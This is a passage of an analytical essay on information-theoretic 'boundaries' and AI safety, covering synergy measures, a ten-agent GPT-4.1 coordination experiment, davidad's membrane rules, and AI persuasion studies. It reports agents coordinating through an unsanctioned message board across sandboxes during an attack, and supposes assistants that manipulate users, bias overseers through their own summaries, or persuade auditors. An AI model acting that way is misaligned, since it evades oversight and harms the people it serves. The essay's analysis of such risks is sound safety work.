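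In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that this vocabulary should become the standard. AI researchers use "synergy" for interactions between parts of a network, the advantage of teams over single agents, and much else, so their claims are hard to compare or even dispute. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for its task.

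Ordinary mutual information gives only three equations for the four amounts, so calculating them requires a separate definition of one. Researchers have proposed many such definitions, but Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of the requirements behind them contradict each other and that none is best for every purpose.

The definitions disagree even on small systems. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the inputs are fair and independent, together they carry 0.811 bits about the output, and each alone carries 0.311 bits. One common definition sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another defines synergy as the most information anyone could reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input by itself, which gives 0.311 bits.

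The shared note has the same ambiguity. The present note carries 0.531 bits about the next note, and the user's bit, which is independent of the present note, carries 0.029. Together they carry 0.639. If redundancy is the smaller of the two individual amounts, the user contributes nothing unique and 0.108 bits are synergistic, which equals the infiltration of the cut with the note and context inside. If independent sources can't be redundant, the user contributes 0.029 unique bits and the synergy falls to 0.079. The infiltration is 0.108 bits either way, so this dispute doesn't affect Critch's measure, only attempts to say what kind of information has leaked.

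Riedl and Rosas reply to critics that simpler measures are often good enough, and that the decomposition is useful mainly because it shows what those measures mix together. This is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to calculate a value, particularly since the full calculation becomes intractable with six or more sources.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

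*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents do worse at this task when they behave alike. If the target is 183 and all ten agents guess 18, the total is 180, which is too low. If they all then move to 19, the total is 190, which is too high. They can alternate between these two guesses forever. They would win if seven guessed 18 and three guessed 19.

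Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The first used a plain prompt that explained the game and recommended searching by halving the range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added what Riedl calls a theory-of-mind prompt, which told agents to think about what the others might guess.

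One test, the practical criterion, asks whether the group's total error V predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses do when their contributions are added up:

I(V;V′) − Σ I(Xₖ;V′)

Another measures the synergy between two agents' guesses in predicting their joint next guesses, and takes the median over all pairs. A third measures how much information three agents' guesses together provide about the group's next error. To keep the estimates manageable, Riedl reduced the guesses to two levels, high and low.

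Short recordings can produce apparent synergy by accident, so Riedl compared each result with shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any lasting roles, and shuffling blocks of rounds destroys coordination over time. Riedl also used a stricter baseline of simulated agents that each halve the range mechanically and never coordinate. The table gives p-values, and a small p-value means the measure exceeds its baseline by more than chance would easily explain.

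| Test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Pairwise synergy with three levels, after removing linear trends | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Pairwise synergy with three levels, against mechanical halving | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The second row shows the clearest result, which is that the theory-of-mind prompt made the groups much more predictable from their members' guesses. However, a third agent added almost nothing to the best pair, so the agents were mostly supplying overlapping information. Riedl attributes this to the agents all adjusting to the same group feedback. Agents also differed from each other more consistently with personas, and most consistently with the theory-of-mind prompt, which told them to consider the others'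 roles and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prompt can steer a group's structure, but weaker evidence that roles arise on their own.

The evidence for synergy is less stable. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of single groups had a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance, so an engineer could conclude little from testing one group. The combined result over all groups was still highly significant, which can happen if many groups deviate slightly in the same direction or a few give extreme values.

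With two levels, pairwise synergy was significant in 37 per cent of plain groups, 44 per cent of persona groups and 18 per cent of theory-of-mind groups. When Riedl changed both the definition of redundancy and the correction for small samples, the overall share fell from 32 to 20 per cent. In the last two rows of the table, the conditions that pass with one baseline fail with the other. Riedl argues that mechanical halving is the stricter test because it separates coordination from agents merely following feedback, and that the high value of 0.991 comes from sparse data. That may be right, but it means the choice of baseline determines which groups count as collectives.

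The three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often groups found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success by itself, but their combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs both shared aims and complementary contributions. The estimated indirect effect of the theory-of-mind prompt on success, through synergy, was borderline significant (p = 0.053).

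Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 8B found the number in at most 14 per cent of games, while Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 found it in 51 to 75 per cent. Gemini had the highest success rate of the four in all three conditions, but its combined result on the practical criterion wasn't significant (p = 0.662), although its persona and theory-of-mind groups had significant results when tested separately. Qwen3 tended to reason in circles when the feedback seemed contradictory, so Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess if this happened.

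### Does synergy make a group one system?

The coins and the light suggest that it doesn't. The coins carry a full bit of synergy about the light, but they never affect each other, and nobody would say that this synergy makes them a single system. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in recorded behaviour doesn't show that the parts interact in a correspondingly complex way. They recommend removing or changing parts to support a claim about the mechanism. They also say that the theory doesn't specify which parts, target or timescale to use. In work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that they describe, the parts are attention heads within one language model, and the middle layers are rich in synergy. If synergy is present both among ten agents and inside one of them, it can't determine which level is the system.

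Riedl randomised the prompts, which supports conclusions about what the prompts cause. To find out how much the agents depend on each other, an experimenter could change one agent's guess mid-game and rerun the rest of the game with the same random choices. The other agents would respond only if the change altered the feedback, so while the game continues, each agent can receive at most one bit per round from the rest of the group. The ten agents can therefore show statistical signs of being a collective even though very little information can pass between them.

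The agency could run the same test on its conference agents by changing one agent's hotel choice and checking whether the others book different flights. It would also have to look for channels that nobody designed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the research institute METR, found that OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt's summary, the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board were in separate sandboxes, so the declared boundaries weren't the actual ones.

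## Users and operators

An engineer can test the boundaries between ten AI agents by changing one agent's hotel choice and observing the other nine, but she can't rewrite a customer's thoughts to locate the customer's boundary. Yet safety researchers became interested in boundaries mainly to protect people. If a program could identify a person's boundary, it could follow a rule against crossing it.

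### A safety rule with little ethics in it

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, has the most ambitious plans for such a rule. He wants AI systems to satisfy safety criteria that people can verify. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, the criteria include not violating the natural boundaries of humans, and the scheme can work even if the AI never values people for their own sake. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) quotes his idea of a "night watchman", an AI without rivals that guarantees its citizens a baseline of security and does nothing else. One way to build it would be to have it minimise boundary violations.

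A rule to preserve boundaries is attractive because designers would have to specify very little. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes davidad as saying "we do not need to load much ethics or aesthetics" to make human survival likely. He expects the rule to cover deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer happens inside the Markov blanket and treating it would conflict with preserving the boundary.

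In *Agent membranes and causal distance* (2024), Chris Lakin stresses that membranes don't necessarily depend on preferences. An AI could respect a bacterium, for example, by leaving its membrane intact, without working out what the bacterium wants. Lakin claims only that this approach would provide a bare minimum of safety. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, davidad agrees that designers would also have to specify some goals separately, such as clean air and water.

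Under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (Lakin, 2024), a reader asked what counts as piercing a membrane, and davidad answered with a definition. Take a model of the world in which influence reaches a person only through the normal channels. An action pierces her boundary if it makes this model less accurate, compared with the best model that uses the same variables but lets influence cross anywhere. He then applied the definition to the reader's examples:

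| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking and so distracting someone | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the normal flow of information through the senses |
| Destroying all her food sources | Almost surely not | The AI needs separate goals, such as providing food and water |
| Withholding a cure | Definitely not | Failing to help isn't an impact |
| Enclosing her house in concrete with her inside | Probably | The model assumes that people can walk to nearby streets |
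| Offering a bad trade that an advertisement has primed her to accept | Definitely not | The person offering it didn't corrupt her tendencies |
| Showing her the advertisement | Maybe | Typical advertising fits the model, but an unprecedented superstimulus wouldn't |

These answers depend heavily on what is typical. Davidad adds that pouring more concrete around someone already effectively imprisoned would cause no additional error, so the rule protects her less once she is confined. In the same discussion, Lakin concluded that he no longer wanted to treat piercing as necessarily objective. That is a substantial concession, since Critch hoped that agents with different values would recognise the same boundaries.

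### Surgery and consent

The critic who quotes davidad's remark about cancer objects that a surgeon also intrudes into a patient's boundary, but ethically. Lakin replies that there is no conflict if the patient consents, though he adds that consent doesn't always cancel a violation. Davidad also uses the surgeon example, to show that without some way to express consent, an overzealous protector would stop the blade from puncturing the skin. He thinks Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", which would govern such crossings, would be better than his own version, but he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics.

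Critch's exception for crossings that a system's own decision rule permits might help here. Paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, show how this could work without a mind or a signed agreement. Two paramecia sometimes join and exchange genetic material, which changes the inside of each cell. A ban on all crossings would forbid this, but the exchange is compatible with the way each cell runs itself, because each joins through its own response to its partner and both usually go on living as paramecia.

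Viruses make this account harder to defend. A commenter on Lakin's post points out that cells often let viruses through their membranes, just as they let in nutrients. In that sense the cell's decision rule permits both. Critch's requirement that the rule keep fitting over time distinguishes viruses from nutrients when the infected cell bursts, but it doesn't rule out a parasite that lives inside its host for years without obvious harm.

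The infiltration formula can't replace consent either, because it misses influence that a system's own state already predicts, as with the flower whose internal clock predicts the daylight. A surgeon's cut that the patient expects adds fewer bits than an unexpected wound, but so does a beating that a prisoner expects, even though he hasn't consented to it.

A person can at least consent by doing something observable, such as signing a form, but how much a signature counts depends on what led to it, which may include influence from a very persuasive AI. Some cases would also still require a value judgment. A commenter on the dialogue with davidad asks whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries exist to keep metabolism going, and how much of a toxin one person may give another. The limit can't be zero, since everyone breathes out carbon dioxide.

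### Persuasion

When a customer reads a message, it reaches her through the passive boundary. If someone already knows her complete present state, including the words in front of her, learning who wrote the message or why doesn't help them predict her next thought. Infiltration is therefore zero, whether the message is a train timetable or a lie tailored to her.

The best available reply uses the other half of Critch's definition, which requires a decision rule that keeps fitting behavior. Suppose the customer accepts one offer of travel insurance in ten, but after months of targeted messages she accepts nine in ten. Predictions from the old rule would then be off by 2.54 bits per offer, by the Kullback–Leibler measure. Manipulation would therefore show up later, as a poorer fit between her behavior and the old rule.

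This works for extreme cases, such as talking someone into drinking poison. In other cases, the result depends on which rules the modeller allows. A richer rule could include how much the user trusts the assistant and how messages change that trust. It would predict that she accepts one time in ten while her trust is low and nine times in ten once it is high, with no error at any point. Messages affect her only through her senses, so such a rule always exists if her internal state includes everything relevant about her.

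The modeller could keep the old, simple rule, but then any lasting change of mind counts as damage. If the customer reads an honest report about cancelled flights and starts buying insurance nine times in ten, the error is again 2.54 bits. The error shows that she has changed, but not whether someone manipulated her.

Davidad calls persuasion a weak point of the boundary concept. He suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people, and having human-level AIs reject any action that amounts to a meaningful message. That might suit a system that acts as a night watchman, but it would rule out any chat assistant with superhuman abilities. He also mentions a criterion for deception, but applying it means modelling what people believe, and he acknowledges that such models aren't fully accurate. It would also require some of the knowledge of people's minds that the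 membrane approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How persuasive ordinary text can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with a neutral, non-political chat.

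| Human persuaders | Their effect | How much larger the AI's effect was |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After coaching, they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly.

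The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

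In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three studies 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

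All this influence entered through the participants' eyes, so infiltration was zero. A test for lasting damage to the decision rule would also find little, because the participants were nearly back where they started. But even temporary influence can win a vote or a donation, and neither is undone when the influence fades. The experiments don't show what months of daily conversation with one assistant would do.

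Davidad's comparison with typical human contact wouldn't clearly detect the influence either. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of people. A model of ordinary persuasion that predicts 30 per cent would have an error of only 0.10 bits per conversation with the AI, so detection would depend on how much error the modeller tolerates.

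A limit on how much text an AI may send, and how fast, looks more practical. An engineer could check it without modelling anyone's beliefs, and it would remove the advantage the researchers measured. But it would still let an AI be as persuasive as a coached debating champion and talk to millions of people at once.

### Protecting Steve

Even a rule that dealt with persuasion might not stop someone from using an AI to hurt another person. A critic commenting on Lakin's post imagines a man, Steve, whose membrane no AI may cross or look into. Bob knew Steve before this protection existed and wants to hurt him. Bob's AI uses Bob's memories to work out what kind of minds Steve would care about, creates them and makes them suffer. Steve never finds out, so nothing inside him changes, and no new information leaves him. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore both zero.

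One could deny that this hurts Steve, since he never feels anything. One could also protect the created minds with membranes of their own, although a mind that begins its existence in pain had no earlier boundary to pierce. The critic accepts that designers can close this loophole. But a clever AI would find others that no human can think of, just as it might escape from a box whose designers had closed every exit they knew about.

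The critic therefore wants protection to start earlier, when an AI acquires its preferences. The criticism is aimed mainly at Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal to build an AI that does what humanity as a whole would want under idealised conditions. The critic argues that a few fanatics who believe heretics deserve eternal torture could dominate the result. If they consider Steve a heretic, he faces a powerful AI that aims to hurt him, and he had no real say in its adopting that aim. The alternative would give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. Steve's membrane would then cover a decision about the AI's goals as well as his body and mind.

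Extending the membrane this way creates fewer conflicts than including everything Steve cares about. Two neighbours can each have a say in an AI's goals for what happens to them, even though they can't both have the final say over what stands on the same piece of land.

The argument is convincing for the case the critic has in mind, a very capable AI that already wants to hurt someone. The critic allows that membranes could still help in other cases. But the extension is no longer an information-theoretic boundary, because "meaningful influence" over a preference isn't measured in bits. It is also unclear which preferences count as being about Steve. For example, a plan to close the only hospital in his town would affect him without mentioning him. And an AI as persuasive as those in the experiments might get him to approve preferences that are bad for him.

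Another participant expects every definition of a membrane to fail in one of two ways. With a narrow membrane, it will be easy to think of ways to destroy the person without piercing it. A membrane wide enough to prevent this will overlap with other people's, so everyone will constantly have to cross everyone else's and rely entirely on implied consent. A third participant objected that nobody had shown this for every possible membrane. That is correct, but only a working definition would answer the challenge, and davidad's table already contains an example of the first failure, since destroying someone's food doesn't pierce that person's boundary.

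### Can a user and an assistant form one system?

A wider boundary might include the things a person thinks with. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark returns to his example of Otto, who has a mild cognitive impairment and writes down whatever he needs to remember. Clark argues that the entries in Otto's notebook play the same role as other people's long-term beliefs. The notebook can play this role even though it does nothing when closed, just as the stones some birds swallow to grind their food are inert but still part of how the birds digest.

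The philosopher Jakob Hohwy objects that a notebook can't comfortably be part of Otto's mind and also an object that his mind represents. If it were both, there would be two overlapping agents, Otto and Otto with his notebook. Hohwy also thinks the system that keeps itself going in the long run is most likely the ordinary biological organism.

Clark replies that boundaries can move. Spectacles are part of how someone sees while she wears them, but if she loses them, they become an object she has to look for. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly with a different body, diet and way of moving, but remains one living thing. People likewise take up tools and drop them over a lifetime. According to Clark, a person consists of many nested Markov blankets. None is privileged in itself, and which one to use depends on what someone wants to explain.

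Clark's reply to Hohwy is reasonable, but it doesn't tell a protective AI what to do. The AI would need to know whether a customer's file has become part of her yet, and Clark's answer to that question depends on who is asking.

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, offers criteria that researchers could test. The paper argues that an AI system can go from modelling a user's thinking to being part of it. This requires functionalism, the view that a mental function is defined by what it does, whatever it runs on. An AI system becomes part of the user's thinking only if it meets all three of these criteria:

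- Bidirectional adaptation: the AI learns this user's particular way of deciding, and the user comes to think in ways that depend on this particular AI. Zhao suggests a minimum of six months.
- Functional equivalence: the AI does the job about as well as the user, including in new situations, and its internal representations have a similar structure to the user's. If people correctly predict 75 per cent of their own scheduling decisions for the next day, and this varies by 8 per cent between people, the AI has to reach 69 per cent.
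- Causal coupling: changing the AI's state changes what the user does next.

For the first criterion, the mutual information between the states of human and AI, I(H;A), must exceed a threshold, which Zhao would set by measuring human collaborators on the same task. The third criterion is a perturbation test. With H′ for the user's next state and "do" for an intervention, it requires

P(H′ | do(A = a′)) ≠ P(H′)

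With users' permission, an experimenter could randomly change what some assistants have learned about them and see whether those users plan differently. Zhao also requires the change to affect a user differently from others, in a way that reflects what the AI has learned about her. This rules out a search engine, because changing it affects everyone who uses it in much the same way.

The test improves on mutual information alone, which could be high simply because the user and assistant follow the same calendar. But a con artist who has studied his victim also has a personal effect on her, and they adapt to each other. Of the test's criteria, only functional equivalence could exclude him, and it might not if he knows her well enough to predict what she will say.

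Zhao also distinguishes integration from deskilling, in which a person loses an ability. If an assistant has become part of someone's thinking, the two together should do at least as well as the person once did alone. If both the person and the pair get worse at new problems, the person has lost a skill. Zhao concedes that neither of the two studies cited for human adaptation measures everything needed to tell integration from deskilling. The paper reports no experiment of its own, and its classification isn't always consistent. It describes corporate "skills", which copy an employee's expertise into an agent, as meeting all three criteria, but places current ones at levels that count only as tool use.

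Clark places Otto's notebook, the simplest case, inside Otto's boundary, but Zhao's account would put it outside. Zhao's scale has five levels, from static storage to integration across several areas of life, and an ordinary notebook is at the bottom, as a mere tool. An assistant that learns from its user and shapes her plans could be inside her boundary on both views.

If an assistant is inside the user's boundary, nothing it does to her counts as infiltration, because it is no longer part of her environment. A rule against crossing her boundary would protect the pair from everyone else but wouldn't protect her from the assistant. If the assistant began to work against her, it would be like the cancer in davidad's example, and an outside AI that respected the boundary might have to leave it alone.

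### An assistant with private notes

Suppose a personal assistant keeps a customer's notes, including her worries about her health. Assume the assistant is outside her boundary and one entry in the notes has two possible values.

Suppose the assistant changes the entry at one step in ten, in a way she can't predict. Infiltration is then h(0.1) = 0.469 bits per step if the notes are inside the boundary, and zero if they are outside.

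The same applies to reading, where information flows the other way. Suppose she changes the entry herself one step in ten, and the assistant copies it at every step. If the notes count as inside the boundary, exfiltration is 0.469 bits per step. If they count as outside, with her typing as the active boundary, it is zero.

| What the assistant does | Notes inside her boundary | Notes outside her boundary |
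|---|---|---|
| Writes exactly what she dictated | No infiltration | No infiltration |
| Quietly moves an appointment | Infiltration | No infiltration |
| Reads an entry to answer her question | Exfiltration | No exfiltration |
| Reads an entry to sell it to an advertiser | Exfiltration | No exfiltration |
| Deletes everything without warning | Infiltration | No infiltration |

If the boundary around a user excludes her notes, the measure classifies even deleting them all as acceptable, just as it would classify destroying her food. If the boundary includes her notes, the measure correctly distinguishes an entry she dictated from a secret edit, because her request already predicts the dictated entry. But it can't distinguish answering her question from selling information about her worries. It would also classify a deletion as acceptable if she had been warned about it and couldn't prevent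 it.

Privacy poses a further problem. In his dialogue with davidad, Lakin observes that the idea of a boundary fails if someone has a detailed brain scan of another person and can simulate her. The same problem arises to a lesser degree with an assistant, because the better it can already predict a user's notes, the fewer bits it gains by reading them. An assistant that has studied a user for years could read her most private notes with almost no exfiltration.

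Neither placement gives the rule most users would want, which is that the assistant may read the notes to help the user, change them only when she asks, and never pass them on. As with the booking record, engineers can write this rule directly as permissions. Lakin describes a computational membrane in computer systems that use encryption to limit each process to the access it needs. A log of every change and a way to undo it would add protection. But permissions can't control how the assistant uses an entry after reading it. It could use the user's health worries to persuade her to buy something without exceeding its access rights.

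### What operators contribute

The critic who raised the surgeon's case also describes an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone starves, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. Lakin replies that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be theft, because people had planned around it. This reply helps where there is an agreement, but an AI that never promised anything could do the same harm.

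People in this example depend on the machines, but the machines aren't part of them. Clark makes a similar distinction for the bacteria in his body. Each bacterium has its own Markov blanket, and he could easily survive losing many of them. He also concedes that Markov blankets don't settle whether something is part of a mind or merely influences it, because that becomes the question of which blanket to draw.

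AI systems also depend on people in different ways. One operator of the booking assistant might approve or reject each step it proposes, while another only pays for the servers. If the first operator rejects one step in ten, and nothing in the assistant's state predicts which, each answer carries an average of 0.469 bits about what the assistant does next. The second operator makes the same payment every month, so the payment carries no information, even though the assistant would stop running without it.

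These figures don't show whether either operator belongs to the system. A modeller could leave the first operator outside the system and treat his "approve" button as part of the assistant's passive boundary, and infiltration would be zero. But for a safety claim, he counts as a component, because replacing him with a script that approves everything could change the test result. Replacing the operator who pays wouldn't change any answers, as long as the servers stayed the same.

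Besides the list of components in its safety claim, the agency could keep a second list of everything the assistant needs to run. The person who pays for the assistant normally belongs only on the second list. If she cuts the budget and the agency switches to a cheaper model, the assistant's behaviour may change, but that change comes through the model, which is already on the first list.

An operator who approves every step is harder to classify, because in a log his approvals look the same as a payment that never varies. To find out whether he is paying attention, the agency could add a clearly harmful step to a test copy and see whether he rejects it. It should also check what he sees. If he relies on a summary the assistant wrote, the assistant can influence his approval without crossing any boundary of his. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with misaligned objectives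 could persuade the people who are supposed to audit them.
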